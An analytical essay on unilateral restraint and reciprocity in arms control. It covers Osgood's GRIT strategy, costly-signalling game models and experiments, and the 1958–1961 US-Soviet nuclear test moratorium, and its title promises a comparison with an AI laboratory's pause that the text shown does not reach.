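# Unilateral Restraint and Reciprocity: Nuclear Test Moratoria and the Case of an AI Laboratory's Pause

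## The proposal that restraint can invite restraint

Unilateral restraint means giving up something valuable without first obtaining a matching concession from a rival. Early in the Cold War, psychologists and strategists began asking whether such restraint by one side could lead the other to follow. Much of the evidence comes from nuclear testing, which the United States and the Soviet Union each suspended at times when no treaty required it. Companies that build artificial intelligence now face a version of this question whenever one of them halts some of its work while its competitors are free to continue.

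Writers on arms control call a single step of this kind a unilateral initiative. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, define it as a measure by which one or more states reduce or eliminate weapons without necessarily demanding anything in return. They note that a government may hope for reciprocity, but may also want to spend less on defence, quieten critics at home, put pressure on an adversary or leave a legacy. They accept that even a wholly self-interested step can improve relations.

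### What a state gives up when it stops testing

A state tests a nuclear weapon mainly to learn whether the design works. Designers can learn a lot from calculations and experiments with the non-nuclear parts, but for most of the Cold War they needed a full explosion to find out whether a new, smaller or lighter warhead would produce the predicted yield. They also use tests to expose equipment to blast and radiation and to check that an existing weapon still works after a safety change. Governments have also used tests to impress one another.

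A test moratorium is a declared halt to testing that no treaty requires and that the declaring government can end. The government keeps all its existing weapons, and with them the power to retaliate, but forgoes the knowledge it would need to build new ones with confidence. How much it loses depends heavily on timing. Designers lose a great deal if the halt comes in the middle of a modernisation cycle, the years in which a state designs, tests and deploys a new generation of weapons. If they have just finished a long series of tests, they may lose almost nothing for a while, since they would have spent the time studying the results anyway. The loss grows if the halt drags on, as test sites decay and experienced staff leave.

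A treaty can take years to negotiate, and its obligations then start for both sides together, usually with agreed means of verification and terms for withdrawal. A unilateral step can be faster. Mikhail Gorbachev announced a Soviet test moratorium on 28 July 1985 and began it on 6 August. Bidgood and Revill count such speed among the advantages of unilateral steps, along with each state's freedom to choose a measure that suits its own forces. The drawbacks also come from acting alone. A government can reverse its decision without the rival's consent, and the rival, having no agreed right to inspect, must rely on its own instruments.

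Those instruments work fairly well for large nuclear explosions. An atmospheric test produces a flash, a pressure wave and radioactive debris, which winds carry across borders and aircraft with filters can collect. Seismometers thousands of kilometres away record the tremor from an underground test. The instruments are less reliable for small underground explosions, whose signals can resemble those of minor earthquakes, and for test preparations, which cause no tremor.

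### Why negotiation stalls

The best-known argument that restraint can invite restraint came from Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois who mainly studied language and meaning. He turned to the Cold War in *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism* (1959), named his strategy in a monograph, *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960), and explained it at length in the book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962).

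Osgood's account of the arms race starts from a habit of mind he called psycho-logic. People find a consistent picture easier to handle than a mixed one, so they assume that if "we" are kind and fair, "they" must be cruel and unfair. *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983), a late restatement for his old college's alumni magazine, gives the example of a country that sends troops to a friendly nation on an enemy's border. The public finds the move acceptable when its own side makes it and dastardly when the other side does.

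Both publics and both governments reason this way. A government that adds missiles because it feels threatened considers them defensive. Its rival sees a hostile power arming and arms in turn, and each takes the other's buildup as further evidence of bad intentions. Osgood thought fear made this cycle harder to break, because people under stress fall back on their most habitual responses when they most need a new one. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, a Harvard Crimson report on a talk he gave to a student disarmament group in October 1961, says he concluded that disarmament negotiations "seem futile" in such an atmosphere. Each delegation suspects that the other's concessions are tricks and waits for it to make the first real one.

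Osgood saw a way out in the same mechanism, because if each side copied the other's hostile moves so promptly, it might copy friendly ones too. In the talk he pointed to a small exchange early in 1961, which consisted of a Soviet gesture over an American RB-47 reconnaissance aircraft and President Kennedy's repeated assurance that U-2 spy flights had stopped. He said this was enough to alter the "editorial images" of both countries.

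Osgood listed four features of deliberate escalation: one side begins each step on its own initiative, the step pushes the opponent to respond in kind, the steps grow by degrees, and tension rises. Keeping the first three and reversing the last gives a strategy of deliberate de-escalation. Horowitz opens his essay *Unilateral Initiatives* with a quotation from the political scientist Mulford Sibley, who drew the same parallel. Sibley observed that a long series of unilateral acts, not an agreement, had created the arms race, and that the open question was whether unilateral acts could work as well in the other direction.

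### The rules of GRIT

Osgood called the strategy GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, though his wording varied a little over the years. The Harvard Crimson reported his working definition of an initiative as a military, cultural, economic or diplomatic activity that is peaceful in itself and offers the other side a template for an equivalent. He suggested, for example, that the United States withdraw from some foreign bases, or make its early-warning system work in both directions to show that it did not mean to strike first.

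Osgood wrote ten rules in 1983, beginning with those that protect the side making the offer. That side must keep enough nuclear force to inflict unacceptable retaliation after an attack. He regarded this force as both a deterrent and a secure base from which a state could take small risks. The initiator must also keep enough conventional force to meet conventional aggression, with rough parity wherever the two sides confront each other, so it should begin its initiatives in the regions of least tension. If the rival responds in good faith and in proportion, the next step can be larger; otherwise, the initiator continues with steps of about the same risk. The steps should vary in kind and place so that the initiator does not steadily weaken itself in any one area and the rival does not feel cornered in one.

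Other rules concern how to draw a response from the rival. The initiator declares at the outset that it has shifted its whole policy towards reducing tension, and it keeps threats out of that policy because, in Osgood's view, a threat and a promise from the same source destroy each other's credibility. It publicly announces each step some time before carrying it out and identifies the step as part of the declared policy, which helps to shape how the rival interprets it. It avoids opening with a large, sudden step, which the rival might read as a loss of nerve and try to exploit. Each announcement explicitly invites the rival to reciprocate in whatever form it prefers. Osgood thought that specifying the exact response would amount to a demand, which carries a threat. He also believed that nothing softens an opponent so much as "his own, voluntary act of reciprocating".

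The remaining rules concern how the initiator proves its sincerity. It carries out every announced step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. It continues for a considerable period even if the rival doesn't respond. Osgood compared the effect to steady pounding on a nail, and conceded that this rule angered most military men. The steps should also be as unambiguous and verifiable as possible, especially the early ones, when suspicion is greatest and the risks are still small.

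A test moratorium fits some of these rules better than others. It leaves the power to retaliate intact, a government can announce it in advance and set a date for it, and other countries can verify most of it with their own instruments. But it is only one step in one sphere, and Osgood wanted many steps in several spheres. It is also hard to graduate, because although a government can limit a halt to certain kinds of test or to a few months, beyond that it is either testing or not.

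The rule about persistence is hard to use in judging real cases because Osgood's ten rules do not say how long a "considerable period" is. An advocate can always reply that a moratorium that drew no response was too short, and unless a stopping point is fixed beforehand, it is difficult to say what would count as failure.

### What GRIT is not

Critics often mistook GRIT for unilateral disarmament, which Horowitz defines as the total and rapid dismantling of a military establishment, or at least of its nuclear arsenal, whatever the opponent does. Advocates of unilateral disarmament accepted large risks because they thought the arms race was more dangerous. Fromm (1960) made the full argument in *The Case for Unilateral Disarmament*, but granted that complete disarmament was not practical for either superpower in the near future. He wrote that graduated steps carried a definite risk at each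 stage but never a crippling one. He also distinguished trusting an opponent's morals, which he thought unwise with political leaders in general, from trusting only that the opponent is sane and will act on intelligible aims such as survival. At the start, GRIT requires trust in the opponent's sanity but little trust in its morals.

Tit-for-tat, a rule from the theory of repeated games, also starts with a cooperative move, after which the player copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. If two players following this rule both defect in the same round, they both defect in every round after that. The arms race, as Osgood described it, was already in that state. A player following GRIT makes a small cooperative move in that situation and, if the rival does not reciprocate, makes another of about the same size. A cynical rival can accept each concession and give nothing in return.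 Osgood's protection against this was to keep the concessions small until the rival reciprocated.

In a negotiated bargain, neither side moves until both have agreed on what each will do. Under GRIT, one side moves before any agreement, and the two sides' moves need not be the same or even of equal worth. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a Portland magazine that reprinted passages from the 1962 book, quotes Osgood as saying that GRIT is "more like courtship than marriage", with each party watching the other and sometimes leading, sometimes following. He hoped GRIT would supply the momentum that negotiations lacked, and did not mean it to replace treaties.

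### Revisions and objections

The rules changed over two decades. According to the book, as quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, the opponent should be unable to predict the field, place or time of an initiative until it is announced. The 1983 list omits this rule. In the book, the initiator was also supposed to persist through "events of a tension-increasing nature elsewhere", a phrase missing from the later rule on persistence. Bidgood notes in a 2021 article on GRIT and US-Russian relations that a 1980 paper by Osgood had already expanded the criteria to ten and put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defects.

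That emphasis does not remove the worry about defection. Bidgood cites Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states, who notes that nothing in GRIT ensures that a partner who has been reliable over small things will stay reliable over large ones. The temptation to cheat grows with the size of the steps. Small steps have a different problem, because a step small enough to be safe may demand too little to convince anyone. Bidgood and Revill advise states that want a response to choose measures that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, which is hard to reconcile with Osgood's advice to take small risks. They also recommend talking to the rival privately before any public announcement, so that the offer does not look like propaganda. Osgood, by contrast, wanted publicity because it brought pressure from world opinion.

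Other critics rejected the diagnosis. Time's *Throwing the Book*, a hostile report on a volume of essays to which Osgood had contributed, complained that nearly all its authors blamed the Cold War on American hostility "and not the other way around". Horowitz, who had far more sympathy for the proposal, thought its advocates had treated a conflict of national interests as a conflict of wills. He added that many people had a stake in the contest, including workers whose jobs depended on military production. His objection seems to me the deeper one, and it does not depend on anyone being malicious. A run of reassuring acts may correct two governments' misreading of each other, but there is no such error to correct if they understand each other and want incompatible things.

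### Four questions for each case

Whether GRIT works is thus a question about particular rivals at particular times, and the historical cases need the same examination each time.

A government that has "stopped testing" may have given up all tests or only those in the atmosphere, permanently or until a stated date, and it can keep a test site ready throughout.

A halt in the middle of a modernisation cycle may be announced in the same words as a halt just after one, so the wording may not show what a state gave up by stopping when it did.

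The rival may match the initiator's step, offer something else, or ignore it while an ally or a third country responds instead. Silence is ambiguous because the rival may distrust the offer, or may believe it and still prefer to go on testing. Better proof from the initiator might persuade the rival in the first case but would not in the second.

Restraint is reciprocal when an actor adopts it because its rival did. Two governments may both stop testing because their own programmes have reached a convenient break, because money has run short, or because the same public is alarmed at both of them, and from outside this looks just like one following the other. Crediting the first mover requires some sign that the second would otherwise have continued, such as cancelled plans for further tests or records in which its leaders give the rival's halt as their reason.

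## When a costly step should persuade a rival

A government that watches its rival stop testing has to guess at the motive, and the announcement is little help. The halt itself is more informative if an insincere government would lose more by it than a sincere one. Political scientists call such a step a costly signal. Observers can infer something about the rival's motives from it because an insincere government would lose too much by copying it.

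Political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the best-known account of how such signals build trust, which he defines as the probability a player assigns to the other side preferring to return cooperation rather than exploit it. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he showed that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A much simpler model can show what a signal has to achieve.

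### A threshold for joining

Suppose the initiator has already halted its tests and the rival is deciding whether to join. Compared with going on testing, joining gains the rival an amount G if the initiator is sincere and loses it an amount L if the initiator is not. A sincere initiator keeps to the halt as long as the rival does. An insincere one uses the time to prepare and then resumes with a lead. If the rival believes with probability p that the initiator is sincere, its expected gain from joining is

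pG − (1 − p)L

and this is above zero only when

p > L / (G + L).

With G = 2 and L = 6, the threshold is 6/8, or 0.75. A rival that puts the probability of sincerity at 0.5 expects to lose 2 by joining, so it keeps testing, even though it would join if it trusted the other side.

Now let the initiator take a costly step that 90% of sincere actors in its position would take, but only 20% of insincere ones. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the rival's new belief:

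(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

That is above the threshold, so the rival joins. If 80% of insincere actors would also have taken the step, the same calculation gives 0.45/0.85, or about 0.53, and the rival stays out. The initiator may have acted in the same way and with the same intentions in both cases, but the cost would have deterred fewer insincere actors in the second. The timing of a test halt therefore matters a great deal. A halt in the middle of a modernisation cycle may resemble the 20% case, whereas one that begins just after a long test series resembles the 80% case.

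The effect of a step also depends on the rival's initial belief. A belief of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, and a step multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two percentages, which is 4.5 for the stronger step above (90/20) and barely more than 1 for the weaker (90/80). A rival that starts at 0.4 or below will therefore stay out even after the stronger step. If it starts at 0.25, one such step raises its belief to 0.6, and a second, equally informative step raises it to about 0.87. Osgood's preference for a series of initiatives makes sense on these numbers, provided that each step supplies fresh evidence. A second step may not, since a government that accepted the disadvantage of the first in order to deceive may be prepared to accept that of the second.

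### Rivals that a signal cannot move

Everything so far assumes that the rival wants the deal. If G is below zero, the rival would rather continue even at p = 1, when it is certain that its partner is sincere. A government that thinks its own weapons need testing, as the Reagan administration did in 1985, is in this position. It would stop only if it gained less from testing or if testing did it more harm at home or abroad.

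Some rivals have their own reasons to stop, regardless of what the initiator does. For such a rival, L is below zero, meaning it is better off stopping even if the initiator cheats. Its halt then matches the initiator's but is not a response to it.

Restraint that continues unanswered can also lower G, the rival's gain from joining rather than staying out, because staying out is more attractive if the initiator will hold back regardless. Suppose the rival gets a benefit worth 1.5 from the initiator's halt even while its own tests go on. If it expects the halt to end soon unless it responds, joining is still worth nearly 2. If it expects the halt to last anyway, joining adds only 0.5, the threshold rises to 6/6.5, or about 0.92, and the earlier belief of 0.82 is no longer enough.

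The persistence that GRIT requires of the initiator therefore raises p and lowers G. Each further month of restraint is evidence of sincerity, but it also gives the rival more reason to think it can have the benefit without reciprocating. The initiator could protect G by setting a deadline, but a deadline implies a threat to resume, and Osgood wanted no threats in the policy.

### What kind of cost

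Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs, which are penalties their own public will impose later if they fail to follow through on a threat or commitment. Or they can sink costs by paying at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. Publicly promising not to be the first to resume testing ties a leader's hands to some extent, while dismantling a test site sinks a cost.

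The distinction matters for reassurance because the two kinds of cost affect honest and dishonest governments differently. A leader who means to keep a promise expects never to face the penalty for breaking it, so the penalty deters mainly those who plan to break it. It is a weak deterrent where the public cannot punish a leader, or would cheer when the tests resumed. Money spent at the outset is gone whether or not the government is sincere. An insincere government might even spend it more readily, if it expects to gain from a rival that has lowered its guard. A rival can learn more from a sacrifice that removes something an insincere government particularly wants. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives the example of cuts in military investment, which are a large sacrifice for an expansionist state, because they limit its capacity for attack, and a smaller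 one for a state that does not want to expand.

A moratorium fits neither of Fearon's categories very well, since much of its cost is incurred month by month as designers go without data. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two types, instalment costs and reducible costs, and a test halt looks most like the first. In his experiments, each of the four mechanisms could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. If a halt works by instalments, a rival has some reason to wait before responding, because the halt reveals little in its first month and considerably more by its twelfth. By then, however, the rival may have grown used to benefiting from the halt without reciprocating.

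### How large the first step should be

Kydd's model adds the initiator's own fear, which the threshold leaves out. It combines two standard games, one of which is the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In a typical version, both players get 20 if they cooperate and nothing if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 40 and a lone cooperator loses 20. Each player gets more in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. In the terms used above, G is 20 minus 40, so a player gets less by cooperating in a single round, however much it trusts the other.

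The other game is the stag hunt, in which a player would rather return cooperation than exploit it but still does badly by cooperating alone. In Yoder and Haynes's example, this "benign" player gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from defecting on a cooperator, 0 from mutual defection and −1 from cooperating alone. G and L are both 1, so the threshold is 0.5. A "hostile" player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from defecting on a cooperator, and its other payoffs are the same. Each player knows its own type but knows only the probability, t, that the other is benign.

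The two players play twice. The stakes in the first round are α times those in the second, so the first round can serve as a test. Suppose that benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile ones defect, and let t be the chance that the other player is benign. A hostile player who imitates a benign one gives up α in the first round, whatever the other player does, for a chance t of gaining 2 by treachery in the second. Imitation is not worthwhile if α is greater than 2t. A benign player who cooperates in the first round gains α if the other is benign and loses α if the other is hostile, and has a chance t of reaching mutual cooperation, worth 2, in the second. The benign player should therefore take the risk if α is less than 2t/(1 − 2t), or at any stakes if t is at least one half.

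Between those limits, benign players would take the first step and hostile ones would not. If t is one in three, the first round can be worth between two-thirds of the later stake and twice that stake. If t is one in ten, it has to be worth between 20% and 25% of the later stake. The range narrows as t falls but never disappears, which is the basis of Kydd's claim that security-seeking states can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at first. But when the range is very narrow, two governments with no agreed way of measuring stakes or trust could easily miss it.

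Offensive realists hold that states must plan for the worst because they can never be confident of one another's intentions. They expect unilateral restraint almost never to persuade a rival, because a step either carries so little risk that a hostile state would take it too or is so dangerous that a friendly state would not. Kydd answers that some steps fall between these extremes. On his account, the advice to begin with small risks and the advice to make real sacrifices each hold only within limits that depend on how much distrust there is to overcome.

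### Testing the logic on students

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at an economics laboratory at Purdue University. They collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. For each game, they paired subjects at random and told each subject their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice the second-round stakes. After the first round, each subject guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if correct, and stated how confident they were in the guess.

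Costlier signals were more informative. At the lowest stakes, benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative first moves, so such a move was weak evidence that a player was benign. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85%. Subjects' trust rose more after a cooperative move that put more money at risk. As Kydd's reasoning predicts, pairs of benign players reached mutual cooperation most often at intermediate stakes.

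Players cooperated much less than the model predicts. It predicts that benign pairs should always cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. The highest cooperation rate was just over 40% in the pooled data and 54% with high initial trust. With low initial trust, between 60% and 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes, although neither player had anything to gain from exploiting the other.

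Excessive pessimism explains part of the shortfall. When cooperation had the higher expected payoff for a benign player in the first round, 43.4% of choices were defections. In one high-trust condition, the expected payoff was 65 cents for defecting and 91 cents for cooperating. Where a cooperative move was a reliable sign of good intentions, seeing one raised trust less among players who had defected than among those who had cooperated. The defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65% of the time against 79%. Some people need a stronger signal than the evidence warrants, and an initiator may not know whether it is dealing with one of them.

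Research on attitudes to real disputes supports the same conclusion. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) ran two survey experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people most likely to change their beliefs after a costly signal were those who needed reassurance least, so the signal drove opinions further apart. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, by the political scientist Deborah Larson, makes a similar point about officials, whose distrust may lead them to dismiss a cooperative proposal. In the threshold model, the 90% and the 20% are the observer's own estimates. A suspicious official can decide that most cheats would have taken the same costly step, and replace the 20% with 80%.

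### Gestures that nobody returned

Experiments on unilateral gestures are older than Kydd's model. In *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues (1965) had 64 pairs of male college students at the University of Michigan play an extended prisoner's dilemma. Each player had 20 tokens, all white side up, and could turn over as many as he liked to show the blue side. Each token he turned over reduced his own payoff by one unit and raised his partner's by two. A player could therefore cooperate by degrees, as GRIT recommends, and the extreme outcomes were the same as in the version with payoffs of 20 and 40. For half the pairs, the white sides represented missiles and the blue sides factories.

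Each pair played 55 games, and Pilisuk and colleagues classified the pairs by their play in the last five. Of these, 26 pairs were Doves, who were turning over nearly everything, and 17 were Hawks, who were turning over almost nothing. The other 21, the Mugwumps, had settled into neither pattern. The missile labels made no difference to these totals, and a scale of internationalist attitudes did not predict who would cooperate. One student who actively campaigned for disarmament betrayed his partner by rearming, and explained afterwards that the chance of a killing had been too good to pass up.

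Early play was a better guide. If both players converted at least half their tokens in the same game, even once, the pair was likely to end as Doves. One-sided generosity was also more common among future Doves. In 10 of the 26 Dove pairs, exactly one player had converted more than half his tokens over the first five games, compared with 2 of the 17 Hawk pairs and 2 of the 21 Mugwump pairs. But a unilateral gesture led to a cooperative pair only if the partner soon returned it. Future Hawks made some gestures in the opening games, received nothing back and largely gave up. One student recalled thinking at first that his partner was stupid to let him win, and only later realising that the partner wanted them both to do better.

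The pace of play also mattered. In some games a player had to make his choice in 20 small moves, turning no more than two tokens at a time, although only the final position counted. Pairs that began with these slow games ended as Doves more often than pairs that began with quick ones. Pilisuk and colleagues suspected that the slower format gave players time to rethink the conflict, but they could not rule out boredom or an urge to do something with the tokens.

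None of this proves that generosity caused cooperation, because the students chose their own moves. A player who opened generously may have had a partner who was inclined to cooperate anyway. To test whether generosity was the cause, an experimenter has to control one side's moves and vary them at random, as Pilisuk and colleagues recognised.

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, tested GRIT's components separately in a long series of experiments. Announcing a cooperative intention increased cooperation, repeated conciliatory moves increased trust, and keeping power equal protected the conciliatory side from exploitation. These results support several of Osgood's rules, at least for people who play many rounds and see every move.

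### From students to governments

Yoder and Haynes defend their use of students by arguing that officials, if they are more rational and experienced than undergraduates, should follow the model more closely. Its directional predictions ought then to hold for officials as well. But the same argument implies that officials might cooperate more than the students did, so the 54% ceiling may not apply to them. It is therefore still unknown how often two well-meaning governments would fail to reassure each other.

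The conditions of the games also differed from those governments face. The students at Purdue knew the payoffs and the odds that their partner was benign, both of which governments argue about. They learned the other player's move immediately and without error, so verification was not a problem. A Michigan pair completed 55 games in about an hour and a half, and a wasted gesture cost a few cents. A government may get only a few comparable chances in a decade, and a mistake could affect its security for years. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the mechanism exists than that any particular moratorium should have worked.

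A state is also made up of many players. Kriesberg (1984), in *Social theory and the de-escalation of international conflict*, describes international conflicts as contests among many overlapping groups, including armies, parties, allies and voters, whose domestic disputes follow their own course. For example, American public support for higher military spending began to rise in the early 1970s, while relations with Moscow were improving. A signal may persuade a president but not the legislature, or please voters whom the weapons laboratories then outmanoeuvre. G, L and p can differ for each group.

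Records of what governments did avoid some of these problems. Researchers compile event data by scoring reported diplomatic acts on how cooperative or hostile they were. Using one such collection, Kriesberg lists the years after the Second World War in which cooperative acts outweighed hostile ones. For American acts towards the Soviet Union, these were 1963, 1964 and 1971 to 1976. For Soviet acts towards the United States, they were 1955, 1957 and 1972 to 1975. The lists overlap only from 1972 to 1975. In the earlier years listed, only one side's acts were cooperative on balance, although such a crude count would miss a government that responded by becoming less hostile while its hostile acts still outweighed its cooperative ones.

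Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman used finer measurements in *Three-Way Street* (1990), a statistical study of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China over four decades. They found that one government's earlier behaviour generally helped to predict another's, even after allowing for the second government's own habits. The three powers tended to return cooperation for cooperation and hostility for hostility, though each also tended to carry on as before. Relations with the third power also affected how any two treated each other.

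That is a serious objection to the view that great powers ignore each other's conciliatory moves. It is weaker evidence about moratoria, because most events in such data are ordinary diplomatic acts such as statements, visits and agreements, and few require a government to give up anything like a test programme. Prediction also does not show motive. If a change in the world led one government to soften in March and its rival in May, the first move would help predict the second even if neither government had responded to the other.

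## The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet legislature decreed an end to Soviet nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain, then the only other nuclear powers, to stop as well. Nikita Khrushchev, who had just become premier, set out the terms four days later in a letter to his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai (*Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai*, 1958). The halt covered every kind of test and took effect at once, but the Soviet government would consider itself free to resume if the other two went on testing. His reasons included the harm from fallout, and he cited an appeal to the United Nations by 9,235 academics. He also argued that three countries could agree to stop more easily than the larger number that might soon have the bomb.

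The halt was weak evidence of good intentions, because Moscow gave up very little at first. It had just finished a long test series, while the United States was about to begin Hardtack, a series it had announced well in advance. President Eisenhower complained in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958) of 8 April that the Soviet promise came in "bold headlines" and the condition "in small type". McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, concludes that Moscow timed the offer to its own short-term advantage.

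A permanent halt would have hurt the Soviet Union much more. The United States led in warhead design, and a lasting freeze would have preserved that lead, so McDonnell finds it puzzling that the Soviet Union made the proposal at all. But Moscow could expect its condition for the halt to fail within weeks. American and British tests both resumed on 28 April. The Soviet Union was then free to test under its own terms, though it waited until the end of September.

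### Washington's answer

American officials had expected the announcement and considered making their own first. On 24 March John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, suggested that Eisenhower announce that he would authorise no tests for two years after Hardtack. According to Dulles's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, intelligence agencies thought Khrushchev might announce a halt within two or three days, which would embarrass the United States before world opinion. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons laboratories, strongly opposed the idea, as did senior defence officials. One general warned that allies might think the Americans had become frightened. Those at the meeting dropped the proposal.

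After the Soviet decree, Dulles returned to the question of a test halt. On 26 April he told a group of advisers that the United States might lose Japan, Germany and Britain over the next few years unless it soon showed that it favoured reducing arms. According to the record of the meeting, enclosed with the *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (1958), he asked whether further refinement of nuclear weapons was worth the country's "moral isolation". James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, reported that his committee favoured an inspected halt after Hardtack on military grounds, because the United States would then be ahead. Strauss and the Defense Department replied that the two countries needed different weapons, and that a freeze would leave the Soviet Union with proven warheads for attack and the United States without the warheads it wanted for missile defence.

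John McCloy, one of the advisers, preferred that the United States stop testing unilaterally "rather than merely to say yes to a Soviet proposal". A government that thinks this way may follow its rival while trying not to appear to, which makes reciprocation hard to recognise from public statements.

Eisenhower had proposed that the two sides study how to detect tests. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva from July to late August 1958, designed a worldwide network of control posts, and concluded that it could monitor a ban. American officials took the findings to mean that the network would detect underground explosions of 5 kilotons or more with 80–90% confidence. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.

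The day after the meeting ended, Eisenhower proposed negotiations on a supervised test ban, to open by 31 October (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). The United States would suspend its tests for one year from the start of the talks unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. It would then renew the suspension a year at a time, provided that inspectors were at work and other arms control was making progress.

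Britain didn't want to stop testing before it had an adequate arsenal, and it asked for American weapons data to make up for the tests it would forgo. Congress changed the law in the summer of 1958 to allow more sharing. Britain therefore agreed in good part because of a bargain with the United States, which the Soviet decree could not have provided.

### The rush before the halt

The ten weeks' notice before the moratorium gave the nuclear powers time for more tests. By 10 July, according to Greene's *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (1958), Eisenhower was already inclined to let the Atomic Energy Commission "tack on" any extra tests it really needed, since a political decision was probably close. The American series in the Pacific ended in August, and a second series, Hardtack II, ran in Nevada in September and October. The Soviet Union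 conducted 17 tests in those two months, by McDonnell's count, and two more on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had opened.

By the standard tallies, the United States carried out 77 nuclear tests in 1958, the Soviet Union 34 and Britain 5, a total of 116, up from 55 in 1957. Since 1945 the United States had carried out 194 tests, the Soviet Union 83 and Britain 21. All three therefore entered the moratorium with a large amount of recent test data.

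On 7 November, Eisenhower declared in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the two Soviet tests that month had released the United States from its offer. He said the country would still hold off testing "for the time being" and hoped that Moscow would too. Privately, he thought there had been "more testing than thinking" on the American side as well. No further Soviet tests followed. Eisenhower's persistence was consistent with Osgood's strategy, although the Soviet Union may have stopped simply because it had finished its series.

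### What moved the West

Eisenhower publicly based his offer on the experts' report and mentioned the Soviet halt only in a condition attached to it. But the report cannot have started the change of policy, because Dulles and the science advisers were pressing for a halt in April, and Eisenhower was preparing for one in July, when the experts had barely begun. The experts gave him an answer to the officials who objected that nobody could police a ban.

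Fear of fallout is a better candidate because it influenced both governments. It had grown since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and by 1958 it was a serious electoral concern for allied governments. Eisenhower and Dulles believed that the danger was the weapons, not the tests, but they agreed that the public wanted the tests to end. If fear of fallout had been the whole explanation, both rivals would have stopped testing for the same outside reason.

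The sequence of decisions in Washington suggests that the Soviet decree had an effect beyond that of protest, which had not stopped American testing in four years. Eisenhower's advisers rejected a two-year halt a week before the decree, and he offered a one-year halt less than five months after it. The decree had meanwhile made the United States conspicuous for refusing to stop. The State Department's own history, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Summary of Print Volume III*, records that the administration agreed that the Soviet initiative called for a "new and more flexible position". Even Dulles's proposal of 24 March was an attempt to get ahead of the decree.

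So the Soviet halt probably hastened the Western one, though it persuaded hardly anyone in Washington of Soviet sincerity. Dulles considered it propaganda. In the threshold model, it left p, the American estimate of Soviet good faith, about where it was, and raised G by making continued testing more damaging to American standing with allies. The American halt counts as reciprocation of a kind, but each government was seeking the approval of third parties, so both had reason to care who would be blamed if the arrangement failed.

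### How the halt frayed

The first problem was detecting underground tests. According to *Memorandum of Meeting*, a record of a late 1959 policy review in Foreign Relations of the United States, the Geneva experts had based their judgment of how well the monitoring network would detect such tests largely on a single nuclear shot. Hardtack II provided data from several more, and in January 1959 Killian told Eisenhower that the detection threshold was closer to 20 kilotons than 5.

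The new seismic data also affected the negotiations. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so a network that cannot tell a moderate explosion from an earthquake leaves many suspicious tremors each year. Inspectors must visit the site of each one unless the parties build many more stations or leave smaller tests out of the treaty. The Americans asked for more inspection. Soviet negotiators refused to reopen the 1958 findings, which their own scientists had signed, and treated the new data as an American pretext for leaving the talks.

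Dulles thought by then that there was "not one chance in a hundred" that Moscow would accept adequate controls. In February 1959 his deputy Douglas Dillon told a White House meeting that propaganda had moved "into the ascendency" and that the aim was now to avoid blame for failure. Eisenhower still hoped for a treaty. In April he offered to ban only atmospheric tests, which would need far less inspection. Khrushchev dismissed this as "deceptive to the world", then accepted the principle of inspections up to an agreed yearly quota. McDonnell suggests that the two sides stayed flexible partly to look reasonable and partly because they had not quite given up.

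In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their halt to the end of the year. The Soviet government responded with an open-ended pledge, which Time reported as a promise not to resume "until somebody else does". The United States then had to either resume testing first and take the criticism or let the suspension continue. In October Dillon warned against giving Moscow a "de facto uncontrolled cessation" of tests. Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York called on television for new tests, perhaps underground. John McCone, the new head of the Atomic Energy Commission, said he would extend the halt only week by week.

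A second meeting of experts in December ended in recriminations. On the 29th, in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower announced that the American commitment would lapse in two days. The United States considered itself "free to resume" testing but would give notice first, and would continue weapons research and laboratory experiments in the meantime. From January 1960 two national policies replaced the common moratorium, with the Soviet Union promising not to test first and the United States promising only to give warning before it tested.

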